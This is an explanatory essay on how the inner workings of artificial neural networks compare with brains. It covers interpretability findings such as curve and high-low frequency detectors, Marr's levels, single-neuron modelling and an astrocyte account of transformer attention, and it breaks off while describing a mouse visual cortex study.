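# Comparing the Inner Workings of Artificial Neural Networks and Brains

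## What is being compared, and at which level

Artificial neural networks are computer programs made of many simple, connected elements. Their design goes back to a 1943 attempt to describe the nervous system mathematically. Researchers who examine trained networks often report structures that neuroscientists already knew from animals, such as detectors for edges, elements that respond to a single person or concept, and grid-like maps of space. But a network's elements differ greatly from brain cells, and researchers disagree about what these resemblances show.

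Some networks that classify photographs have a unit that responds when one side of a small patch of the image holds fine detail and the other side is smooth. Neuroscientists have found cells in the visual cortex of mice that respond to much the same pattern. The network and the mouse may find the borders of objects in the same way, or they may work very differently and merely respond to the same images. The conclusion the evidence supports, and what researchers learn about either system, depend on which aspects of the two they compare.

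### Units, features and recordings

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each neuron, or brain cell, as a logic device that is either on or off, a step that Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) contrasts with the great variety of real brain cells. The modern descendant of their device is the artificial unit, which outputs a number. It multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $a_j$, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and applies a simple function $N$ to the sum:

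$$\text{output} = N\Big[\sum_j a_j x_j + b\Big]$$

A common choice of $N$ replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The units form layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on some task, such as naming the object in a photograph.

Training a network does not explain how it works, so interpretability research looks for an explanation in the network's internal parts and activity. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the field much of its vocabulary, after thousands of hours of studying the units of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The paper defines a feature as a property of the input that the network represents, either in one unit or in a direction (a weighted combination of units in a layer). It defines a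 circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them.

Their fullest example is a family of curve detectors. Each unit responds to a curved boundary with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together the units cover all 360 degrees. This selectivity comes from strong positive weights from simpler curve units in an earlier layer, arranged along the curve to match its tangent at each point, and negative weights from units that prefer the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues then set the weights of such a circuit by hand, following their own description, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

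A unit's or neuron's tuning is the pattern of inputs to which it responds. Neuroscientists were measuring tuning long before anyone trained an image network. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began the work that showed that cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond best to edges at particular orientations. Such experiments capture a small part of what a cell does. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) write that researchers mostly record spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send) or a metabolic stand-in for them, and average the result over time windows, groups of cells or repeated trials. Physiologists then often summarise a visual neuron as a simple function of a weighted sum of its inputs' spike rates. This is the equation above, so the artificial unit is less arbitrary than it looks. Cao and Yamins still call the equation provisional,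 and it leaves out much of what a cortical neuron does.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision in people and machines in the 1970s, used the example of a cash register to distinguish three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information: what it computes and why, which representation and algorithm it uses, and which physical parts carry out the algorithm.

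A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The total should stay the same if the goods are rung up in a different order, or if they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Marr argued that these requirements together fix the operation as addition, and he made the argument without referring to numerals or wires. The machine also needs a way to write numbers and a procedure for combining them, such as decimal digits and the rule of carrying taught in school, though binary notation would work as well. Finally, it needs physical parts, such as gears or transistors.

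Two systems can agree at one of these levels and differ at another. A child who adds on paper from right to left may follow the same algorithm as the register, with entirely different parts. A binary register and a decimal one compute the same sums by different procedures, and two devices built from identical transistors may have no task in common. Marr and Tomaso Poggio published two algorithms for the same problem, matching the images from the two eyes, one in 1976 and the other in 1979. Experiments on human perception ruled out the earlier one as an account of the brain and favoured the later one. Marr argued more generally that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways, so errors can distinguish systems that perform equally well.

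In the mouse example, the agreement in tuning concerns only the representation half of Marr's middle level, which also includes the algorithm. It suggests that both systems represent the same property of an image, but doesn't show how each arrives at that representation or what later stages do with it. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) make the same distinction for networks alone. Semantic interpretation studies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation studies the operations it performs. They argue that without either, a description of a trained network at Marr's middle level is nearly uninformative, because the representation is a list of activity values and the algorithm is whatever happens when the program runs.

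Very different parts can carry out the same function or algorithm, which philosophers call multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiple Realizability* credits Hilary Putnam with bringing the idea into the philosophy of mind. In 1967 he used it against the view that every kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. He argued that if animals with very different nervous systems can all feel pain, then pain is not identical to any one kind of neural state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* classifies memory as probably multiply realizable and water as not, but notes an early objection that all instances of memory might share some physical property.

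The idea makes it legitimate to compare networks and brains, since a difference in material does not rule out a shared algorithm. But it also means that even if a network and a brain do the same job, they may do it in different ways.

### Components, higher levels, or a shared task

Olah and colleagues think that components can be compared directly because of a hypothesis they call universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." If networks with different designs develop the same features, those features may depend more on the visual world than on any one network, and an animal that evolved in that world might have them too. Olah likened the recurring circuits to the shared anatomy of animals in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, and called it "really tempting" to expect the same things in humans.

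Olah and colleagues called their 2020 evidence for universality "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors, and units that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, in four families of image networks, and had seen a few low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They acknowledged that similar responses don't establish that two features are the same, since a detector for fur texture and one for dog bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. Very strong evidence, they suggested, would be for biologists to find a previously unknown feature in the brain after it had been seen in networks, and the detail-against-smoothness units were a candidate. The mouse cells are interesting largely because of this prediction. But it concerns only features, and testing the universality of circuits would also require examining connections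 in the brain.

Other researchers doubt that single components are the right things to compare. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments on the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in which researchers could still read task variables from population activity after excluding the individually selective neurons. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to how much performance depends on it. Work on language models has also found algorithms that stay relatively constant across training and model size while the components that carry them out change. An explanation of the algorithm still holds after such a change, but a brain comparison based on one component might not hold even throughout a single network's training.

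Hu and colleagues do not rule out explanations based on components, and they cite units whose manipulation changes a network's output. They advise treating the choice of a unit, a circuit or a population pattern as the explanation as a hypothesis to test. Researchers who find a selective unit should check whether the computation survives in the rest of the population, and those who find a population pattern should check whether a few units would have been enough. Davies and Khakzar are also wary of interpreting single units, because the assumption that each unit represents one property "is in no way guaranteed to hold".

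Two more distinctions from Hu and colleagues apply to any comparison with brains. First, information can be present in a system without being used. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. Second, a part can matter without anyone knowing what it does. When experimenters suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch, singing breaks down at once. But the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region, which suggests that the sudden silencing disturbed other circuits downstream.

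Cao and Yamins start from the task. Critics of network models point out that units do not spike, that they do not divide into excitatory and inhibitory types, and that the usual training methods look biologically implausible. Cao and Yamins reply that no two animals correspond part for part either. Neuroscientists who compare monkeys commonly predict each neuron $i$ in the target animal $T$ from a weighted sum of the neurons in the same area of a source animal $S$, for every stimulus $x$:

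$$n_i^T(x) = \sum_j a_{ji}\, n_j^S(x)$$

Cao and Yamins propose to hold a network to this same standard, but only once it can take new examples of the kind of input the animal gets and produce the behaviour in question. The right level of description is then the least detailed one that keeps what matters for that behaviour and still predicts it. A model that gave each brain area a single value would fail, because it could not recognise anything. On this view, researchers must identify the shared function before they can say which differences between the systems are important.

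Multiple realizability seems to threaten this view, because two systems can perform the same task with different internal workings. In the second part of the same work, Cao and Yamins answered with what they call the contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a harder task will be more alike. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) have since proved a version of it for artificial networks in *Contravariance Theory*. They distinguish weak alignment, where a linear map (plus a constant) turns one network's activity in a layer into the other's, from strong alignment, where the individual units of the two networks match one-to-one, possibly after rescaling.

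Weak alignment alone does not match individual units across networks, because a linear map can mix them freely. But the function $N$ acts on each unit separately. If $N$ sets negative sums to zero, each unit produces a kink in the network's response where its sum crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove that kink. So if two networks align weakly both before and after this step, their kinks must coincide, and the units that produce them must match. The proportion of matched units in a layer is at least $m/d$, where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number that any such network must use there to perform the task. A harder task means a larger $m$. A further theorem covers minimal networks, roughly those without redundant units. In these networks, alignment at the last layer implies alignment at the earlier ones, except in cases with zero probability when the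 weights are drawn uniformly at random.

If brains met these conditions, the dispute over levels would matter much less for hard tasks, because a match in function would bring a match in components. But it is far from clear that brains meet them. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real brains are minimal and whether learning steers networks toward the exceptions. They only speculate that saving energy would favour minimal brains. The theorems also concern systems that solve the same task, and InceptionV1 learned to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog, which no mouse has had to do. The two may still share a task if it is described more narrowly. Olah and colleagues suspect that the detail-against-smoothness units help the network find the boundaries of objects, especially against a blurred background, and a mouse has to find boundaries too. So whether the functions match depends partly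 on how finely one describes them.

### Unequal evidence

A network is far easier to test than a brain. Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages, though its author professes to know little about neuroscience. A network researcher can record every unit's response to millions of images, without noise, and return to exactly the same units the next day. Neuroscientists can record only a limited number of cells, with a limited number of stimuli, and they soon lose access to those cells. A network researcher can also see all of the network's connections and their strengths, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not give the strengths.

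Image networks apply the same weights at every position in the picture, so the early layers of InceptionV1 contain only about 1,000 distinct units, few enough for people to study one by one. The human primary visual cortex (V1) has about 150 million neurons. Researchers can also delete or edit any unit in an artificial network. Neuroscientists can switch neurons on and off with light, but this gives them coarser control. Every laboratory can study an identical copy of a network, which isn't possible with brains because each one is different.

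Olah's list also includes feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and alters the image until a chosen unit responds strongly. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the unit's response. Neuroscientists have adapted the method by training an artificial network to imitate recorded neurons, then generating images that make the imitation respond strongly. Olah doubts that this shows the same causal link, because an image may contain things that raise the imitation's response but that the real neuron does not need.

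Comparisons between artificial networks and brains are skewed toward tuning, because it is the one thing researchers can usually measure in both. Most reported matches are therefore matches of tuning, while the weights that produce it are known only for the artificial network. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke write that people studying either kind of system face the same problem of how to analyse its internal representations, and that the problem is harder in brains because they are far more complex.

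The two fields may not want the same answer, though. In a keynote at Cosyne 2026, a large computational neuroscience conference, Olah again made the case for networks, arguing that if researchers cannot understand language models, they probably cannot understand the brain. A neuroscientist in the audience, who wrote *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), accepted the technical point but objected that many people interested in intelligent systems in general had already left for AI research, and that those who stayed mostly wanted to understand animals. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, similarly traces much of the controversy over networks as brain models to disagreement about what counts as progress in neuroscience.

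### Four questions for any claimed match

Agreement on those goals is not necessary for judging a particular resemblance. Four questions do most of the work.

1. What did the researchers match? It may be the tuning of single cells, the activity of a population, a pattern of errors or an algorithm, and evidence for one of these is not yet evidence for another.

2. Was the function the same? Both systems should perform the same task, or at least the same identifiable part of one, under a description that somebody could test.

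3. Did anyone check the mechanism? This takes connections or interventions, preferably on both sides, and an intervention that can tell apart rival accounts of what the component does.

4. What else could produce the match? Shared input is one candidate: image networks that learn from natural photographs reliably develop edge filters in their first layer, whatever happens later on. The network's architecture is another, since, as Yamins and Nayebi note, networks with random, untrained weights often predict brain responses well above chance. A flexible linear map will also pick up any task variable that two systems happen to have in common. And sometimes the method is to blame, because, as Hu and colleagues warn, feature visualisation can produce compelling pictures with only a weak tie to what the network computes.

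## One cortical neuron and one artificial unit

A cortical neuron does much more than an artificial unit's equation describes, though researchers dispute how much of this extra activity affects what the cell computes. Machine-learning papers often call the unit a neuron too, and the shared name makes it easy to assume that a unit and a brain cell with the same tuning are the same kind of part.

### What a unit computes

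The equation of a unit, with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_i$, is

$$y = f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.2, and $b$ is −0.1. The sum is 1 − 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A common choice of $f$ sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the output is 0.5. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the sum falls to −0.5 and the output is 0. The unit does nothing else. It keeps no trace of its last output, and its inputs have no location or order of arrival.

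A single unit of this kind can't compute some simple functions, such as "exclusive or" (XOR), where the output should be positive if exactly one of two inputs is on and zero otherwise. For the output to be positive when only one input is on, $w_1 + b$ and $w_2 + b$ must both be positive. For it to be zero when both are off, $b$ must be zero or less. But with both inputs on, the sum is $(w_1 + b) + (w_2 + b) - b$, which is then always positive. A network needs an extra layer of units to compute XOR.

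### A signal through a pyramidal neuron

Pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Most of the work below concerns a large type in layer 5, which *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* describes as a benchmark for how excitatory neurons process information. These neurons receive input from every layer of the cortex and are the main route from the cortex to the structures beneath it. Their dendrites, the branches that receive input, spread around the cell body and extend toward the surface of the brain, where they end in a tuft.

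When another neuron fires, its spike releases a chemical transmitter at a synapse, the junction between the two cells. The transmitter opens receptors in the dendrite, which let current flow. At excitatory synapses, two kinds of receptor carry most of the current. AMPA receptors open and close within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors pass current for tens of milliseconds, and the amount depends on the voltage of the membrane around them, which in turn depends on whether neighbouring synapses have been active. A synapse therefore has no single fixed weight, because the same input can have a much larger effect when neighbouring synapses have been active than when it arrives alone.

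If enough neighbouring synapses are active together, the branch can spike independently of the rest of the cell. In simulations reviewed in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a human neuron from the upper layers could sustain about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, and a rat neuron about 14. The review also describes a human cell whose upper dendrite generates a calcium spike when either of two input pathways is active, but not when both are. As *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains, these calcium spikes are largest when the input just reaches threshold, and they shrink as it gets stronger. One branch can therefore compute XOR, which a single artificial unit cannot.

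Current that reaches the cell body adds up there. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a spike down its axon, the fibre that carries its output. A cell's spikes are roughly the same size, so the information lies in whether and when they occur. Researchers usually compare a unit's output with a neuron's firing rate, which leaves out the timing. A neuron is also harder to excite for a few milliseconds after a spike, so its output depends on its recent history.

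Other chemicals, such as acetylcholine and dopamine, can change how readily many cells respond and how easily their synapses change. Synapses keep changing throughout life, whereas the weights of an artificial network usually stay fixed once training ends. *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov, 2023) cites experiments in which inducing a synaptic change took anywhere from hundreds of milliseconds to tens of minutes.

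Neurons and artificial units also differ in the signs of their connections. Most neurons either excite all the cells they contact or inhibit all of them, a pattern called Dale's principle. A unit can have a weight of +0.8 to one target and −0.3 to another. The cortex can get the same effect by sending the second signal through an inhibitory cell, and it seems to do this all the time. According to *Inhibitory Circuits in Cortical Layer 5*, every pathway into these pyramidal cells brings a mixture of excitation and inhibition. In that case, a single negative weight in the network corresponds to a route through at least one more cell in the brain. InceptionV1's curve detectors depend on negative weights, so a cortical version of that circuit would need extra cells that the network's wiring diagram does not show.

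### How large a network imitates one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the gap in complexity between a cortical neuron and an artificial unit. They trained artificial networks to imitate a neuron and looked for the smallest one that did it well. They used a detailed simulation instead of a living cell because nobody can record all the inputs to a real neuron. The simulation reproduced a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the touch area of a rat's cortex, split into 639 compartments with up to a dozen kinds of ion channel in each. The team put an excitatory and an inhibitory synapse on every dendritic segment and drove them with random spikes whose rates varied over time. The simulated cell fired about once a second.

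The artificial network received the same input spikes as the cell and was trained to predict, for each millisecond, whether the cell would fire. To check the method, the team first tried it on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook model that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. A single hidden unit that received the recent input history was enough to imitate this model well. Training gave the unit positive weights for excitatory inputs and negative weights for inhibitory ones, and the weights shrank with the age of the input at the rate set by the model's leak.

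The detailed cell was much harder to fit well, requiring seven layers with 128 channels each, where a channel is a unit that the network applies at every moment. This network scored 0.991, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike above a random millisecond without one. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

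Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, leaving AMPA receptors to carry the excitation. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units matched this altered cell as well as the seven-layer network had matched the original. So the original network had needed most of its depth to reproduce the effects of NMDA receptors, whose current depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. The comparison is imperfect because the team had to send the altered cell more input spikes to keep it firing at the same rate. Matching the altered cell also still took far more than the one unit that had been enough for the textbook neuron.

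A smaller experiment suggests what the extra layers were doing. The team simulated one branch of a mouse neuron with nine NMDA synapses and found that four hidden units could reproduce its effect on the cell body. One unit responded best when the synapses were active in sequence from the tip of the branch inward. Another combined prolonged input far out on the branch with a precisely timed input near the cell body. Separate units were thus detecting patterns in the order and location of inputs, which play no role in a single artificial unit.

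People soon began using the result to convert between cortical and artificial neurons. ELSC, the researchers' own institute, wrote in *In the Spotlight* that simulating one cortical neuron takes around 600 to 900 simple artificial ones. St Jules (2021) concluded in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* that people who ignore this probably underestimate the computing power of animal brains relative to artificial networks. That may be right, but the number is a poor basis for it, for three reasons.

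- It is an upper bound, as Beniaguev and colleagues stress. A smaller network might do as well if the training had found it, and they tried only two types of architecture.

- It depends on how good a fit one demands. A single hidden layer of 128 units already scored 0.977 on the full cell with its NMDA receptors. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that accuracy had nearly levelled off at four layers. Small differences in score can matter here, though, because spikes are so rare. At the threshold the team chose, 0.2% of the silent milliseconds trigger a false alarm, which is about two false alarms for each real spike (some of them only a millisecond out).

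- It depends on which output one wants to predict. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes work from 2003 in which Poirazi and Mel predicted a pyramidal neuron's output with a network of just two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body. Studies of that period aimed at the average firing rate, which is a much easier target than the millisecond of each spike.

Beniaguev and colleagues point out that only the weights in the imitation's first layer represent synapses. The later layers represent the cell's fixed physics, so experience could not adjust their weights individually, as training does in an ordinary deep network. A cortical neuron may be as complex as a small deep network and still be unable to learn everything such a network can.

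### Transformer parts with no agreed counterpart

Current language models contain more than the plain units described so far. Most of these models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. Three standard transformer operations have no agreed counterpart in the brain.

The most important is attention, which lets each token take in information from others. For every token $i$ the network computes three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The result for token $t$ is an average of the values, weighted by how well each key fits that token's query:

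$$\text{attn}(t) = \sum_i \frac{e^{k_i \cdot q_t}}{\sum_j e^{k_j \cdot q_t}}\, v_i$$

To compute this, the system must have all the earlier tokens available at once and compare each with the current one. Kozachkov and colleagues call this operation non-local in space and time. A synapse, by contrast, has access only to what happens at its own location at roughly that moment.

Transformers also share weights across positions, since the same weights produce the query, key and value of every token. Synapses in different places have no known way of keeping their strengths identical. Transformers normalise signals too. The denominator of the fraction above makes the attention weights add up to one, and a separate step rescales each token's numbers using their mean and variance. Neuroscientists have proposed circuits that could divide one signal by the combined activity of others, but they disagree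 about how real cells would do it.

Kozachkov and colleagues proposed that brain tissue could nevertheless carry out attention with the help of astrocytes, star-shaped brain cells that signal through changes in calcium rather than by firing spikes. One human astrocyte can reach between 270,000 and 2 million synapses, and astrocytes can strengthen or weaken the synapses they wrap around. They are therefore candidates for performing the division in the formula, which needs a single number computed from many places.

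The proposed circuit works in two phases. In the writing phase the tokens arrive one at a time, so that the same synapses serve every position and weight sharing is no longer a problem. A layer of $m$ neurons turns each key into a pattern of activity $\phi(k_i)$. The synapses from this layer to the output neurons strengthen whenever the cells on both sides are active together, and end up storing $H = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^T$. Meanwhile the astrocyte's own connections add up the patterns, $g = \sum_j \phi(k_j)$. In the reading phase a query comes in. The neurons produce $H\phi(q_t)$, the astrocyte's calcium settles at $p = \frac{1}{m}\,g \cdot \phi(q_t)$, and the astrocyte scales the synapses down by that amount:

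$$\frac{H\phi(q_t)}{p} = \frac{\sum_i \big(\phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(q_t)\big)\, v_i}{\sum_j \phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q_t)}$$

This is the attention formula if $\phi(k)\cdot\phi(q)$ is close to $e^{k \cdot q}$. A $\phi$ built from certain random connections followed by a cosine or an exponential approximates this, and the approximation improves as $m$ grows. Kozachkov and colleagues copied weights from a trained language model and a trained image model into the circuit. The circuit's output was very similar to a transformer's when the middle layer had five to ten times as many neurons as a token has numbers.

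The mathematics shows that cells could compute attention in principle, but not that they do, since the paper contains no measurements from brains. Kozachkov and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis and acknowledge its gaps. The circuit needs connections from neurons to astrocytes that change quickly enough to store a sentence, and nobody has yet observed such changes in under a second. The researchers also derive a second circuit that gives the same output without astrocytes, using an inhibitory neuron to do the division. They find it less plausible, but because both circuits compute the same function, evidence that a brain computes it would not establish which circuit the brain uses, or whether it uses either.

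Their circuit can approximate any transformer, which they count in its favour because it might explain why astrocytes are so common across brain areas. But this generality makes the idea harder to test, because the circuit doesn't predict which transformer an experimenter should find. A follow-up, *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023), has the same limitation, since its circuit settles on the output of attention once the inputs, calcium levels and synaptic biases are suitably chosen.

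Kozachkov and colleagues suggest an experiment that could undermine their hypothesis. Researchers would train a transformer and an animal on the same memory task, then silence astrocytes in the animal's hippocampus, a region involved in memory. If the activity there still resembled the transformer's as much as before, that would count against the hypothesis. A drop in resemblance would be harder to interpret, because silencing astrocytes might disturb the hippocampus in many ways unrelated to attention. Experimenters also currently lack a good way to switch astrocytes off and on again.

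### When three features are enough

The biological detail may matter less than this suggests, because a neuron with complex machinery can still do something simple with its inputs in a given situation. Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, using the kind of cell that Beniaguev and colleagues had found so complex.

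They too used detailed simulations, seven in total, based on the shapes of five real neurons from the rat cortex. But the simulated cells received the input they would probably get when something moves a single whisker, rather than random input. The team estimated this input by placing each cell at 81 locations in an anatomical model of the surrounding cortex and activating the other neurons there as in recordings from rats. They then searched the simulated data for what best predicted a spike.

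Three features were enough: how far from the cell body the active synapses were, how recently they had been active, and how long ago the cell itself had last fired. The reduced model is

$$P(\text{spike}) = f\Big(\sum_s u(d_s)\,v(\tau_s) - h(T)\Big)$$

where $d_s$ is the distance of synapse $s$ from the cell body, $\tau_s$ is the time since it was active, and $T$ is the time since the cell's last spike. Excitatory and inhibitory synapses have their own versions of $u$ and $v$, with opposite effects. Apart from the penalty $h$ for a recent spike, this is a weighted sum passed through a simple function, so it is very nearly the equation of a unit. Synapses more than about half a millimetre from the cell body hardly counted.

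For one of the seven cells, the reduced model predicted with 96.7% accuracy whether a whisker movement would trigger a spike within 25 milliseconds. This is the source of the often-quoted 97%. The average across all seven cells was 90.9%, and the lowest was 85%. The weights had similar shapes in every cell, although the cells differed in form and in their ion channels. Most of the variation in how the cells responded to different whiskers came from their inputs.

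Calcium spikes occurred in the dendrites in 18% of the trials examined, and the reduced model did about as well on those trials as on the others. When Bast and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors, the cell responded less to every whisker, and the best weights changed, with distant synapses counting for less and the time window becoming shorter. So NMDA receptors affect the computation. A weighted sum can capture most of their effect here, but not all of it, since the reduced model became almost perfect once they were removed.

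These results cover only passive movement of a single whisker in an anaesthetised rat, and Bast and colleagues say that such a simple description probably will not work in general. The accuracy figures measure agreement with a simulation, and the comparison with living cells is looser. Averaged over cells, the reduced models' responses to the nine whiskers had a correlation of 0.77 with recordings from rats.

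The reduced model's largest omission is that it cannot produce bursts, which are rapid groups of spikes. Bursts are more common in awake animals, and de Kock, Pie and colleagues (2021), in *High-frequency burst spiking in layer 5 thick-tufted pyramids*, report that they encode exploratory touch, in which a rat investigates something with its whiskers. Several of the same researchers, at the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, later found that a sensory signal that produced one spike alone produced a burst of three when it coincided with ongoing input. Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues (2026), in *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins*, therefore leave the form of the reduced model open, to be worked out again for each condition and each model of the cell and its surroundings.

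### A unit, a small network, or nothing fixed

Beniaguev and colleagues needed a deep network to match their cell's responses to a wide variety of random input, while Bast and colleagues, who confined their cell to one situation, needed little more than a single artificial unit. The two results are compatible, because a complicated function can look simple over a small range of inputs. Nobody yet knows how much of the full range a cortical neuron encounters in ordinary life, so it is hard to name one correct artificial counterpart for it.

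If a neuron's counterpart is a unit, then matching their tuning compares parts at the same level of organization. Researchers could then test whether the two also have similar inputs and weights, allowing for the extra inhibitory cells.

If a cortical neuron is itself a small network, the closest match to an artificial unit is perhaps a stretch of dendrite. A neuron and a unit could still have the same tuning, but only their outputs would match, because the neuron might do inside one cell what the artificial network does over several layers. The artificial network's wiring would then be a poor guide to which cells connect to which. Yamins and Nayebi's proof about matching units would also be harder to apply, because many of the neuron's non-linear steps would take place in its dendrites, where spike recordings do not show them.

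The evidence best fits the third answer, that a neuron has no fixed artificial counterpart. What it corresponds to depends on the inputs it receives and on whether we want to predict its average firing rate or the timing of each spike. Some claimed matches may still hold, because most tuning experiments measure average rates over a limited set of stimuli, and a unit may well describe a cell fairly under those conditions. But this has to be shown for the particular cell and stimuli, and a result from anaesthetised rats does not show it for an awake animal looking at pictures.

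## High-low frequency detectors in image networks and mouse visual cortex

Interpretability researchers call units in image networks that respond to fine detail next to a smooth area high-low frequency detectors. The name refers to spatial frequency, which is how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. A bird's plumage has a high spatial frequency, and a blurred background has a low one. Researchers described these units in networks five years before a journal published evidence of similar cells in mice, whereas they discovered edge and curve detectors in animals first.

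### Fifteen units in InceptionV1

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (January 2021), Schubert, Voss and colleagues described 15 of these units in a single early layer of InceptionV1. They had not expected to find them. A family of units for detecting changes in the fineness of a pattern is harder to predict in a network trained to name objects than curve detectors, which are an obvious thing for a visual system to have.

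Schubert and colleagues' first evidence came from feature visualisation. A single image made by this method can mislead, because a unit may respond to several unrelated things and the image may show only one of them. So they also generated images in batches, using a program that favoured differences between the images in each batch. If a unit had also responded to something else, the batch would probably have contained some sign of it. But every image still had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other.

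They also looked for the photographs that activated the units most. Many showed a sharp, textured object, such as a hummingbird's tiny head feathers, against a blurred background. Others showed the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The units can respond to a change in frequency where no object ends, so Schubert and colleagues distinguish them from boundary detectors.

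Finally, the researchers measured tuning curves, a standard tool in neuroscience that plots a response against one property of the stimulus. They drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, then varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two patterns' frequencies. Each unit responded only within a limited range of angles, and together the units covered all 360 degrees. The angles span 360 degrees rather than 180 because a unit that responds to fine detail on the left is different from one that responds to it on the right.

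### Two ingredients

The network could have built such a unit in at least two ways. Earlier units might already respond to frequency changes at particular angles, and the detectors would only need to line them up, much as the curve detectors line up simpler curves. Or the earlier units might respond to fine or coarse patterns at any angle, and the detector's direction would come entirely from how those units are arranged.

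The weights mostly support the second account. Schubert and colleagues used a method called non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few simpler pieces. For detector $k$, the weight from earlier unit $c$ at position $p$ in the patch is roughly

$$W_k(c,p) \approx h_c\,H_k(p) + l_c\,L_k(p)$$

The numbers $h_c$ and $l_c$ cannot be negative and are the same for every detector. They measure how strongly each earlier unit belongs to one of two groups. The maps $H_k$ and $L_k$ can be positive or negative and show where in the patch each group excites or inhibits detector $k$. When the researchers tested images with only one frequency, the first group responded to fine patterns and the second to coarse ones, mostly regardless of angle.

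The two maps are close to mirror images, with $L_k \approx -H_k$. The total input to a detector is therefore approximately

$$\sum_p H_k(p)\,\big[\text{fine}(p) - \text{coarse}(p)\big]$$

where $\text{fine}(p)$ and $\text{coarse}(p)$ are the combined activity of the two groups at position $p$. If $H_k$ is positive on the left and negative on the right, the total is largest when the left side is fine and the right side is coarse. Rotating the map gives a detector for another angle, made from the same two ingredients.

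The account does not fit every earlier unit perfectly. One unit already seems to detect contrasts in texture, but its weights suggest that the detectors use it simply as a sign of high frequency. InceptionV1 also has a narrow stage between the two layers, which may partly explain why the factors are so clean, though Schubert and colleagues recovered similar factors from networks without this stage.

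In the next layer, the detectors mainly support units that respond to object boundaries. Of the 20 units with the strongest connections from the detectors, eight help detect boundaries. These units combine the change in frequency with other evidence, such as edges and colour contrast, and their responses mostly don't depend on which side has the higher frequency. Schubert and colleagues inferred this role from the weights and did not report testing whether removing the detectors impairs boundary detection.

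They found individual units of the same kind in three other networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In all four networks, the units lie between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. A relative of InceptionV4, a version of ResNetV2-50, and AlexNet also build them from a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor, so the networks share the circuit as well as the tuning. The researchers speculated that frequency detection "might well be commonplace in both natural and artificial vision systems".

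### Recording and imitating mouse neurons

The evidence from mice came out of a more general question about which changes to an image a cell in V1 will tolerate. According to textbooks, V1 has two main types of cell. A simple cell responds to an edge between light and dark at one exact place in its receptive field, the part of the visual field that it responds to. A complex cell responds to an edge of the right orientation almost anywhere in its receptive field. Neuroscientists found both types with simple stimuli such as bars and gratings (regular stripes), which may not reveal other kinds of tolerance.

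Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, therefore started by showing awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each. During the viewing, they used a microscope to record calcium levels in thousands of excitatory neurons in the upper layers of V1. Calcium rises when a neuron fires, so the recordings measure spikes indirectly.

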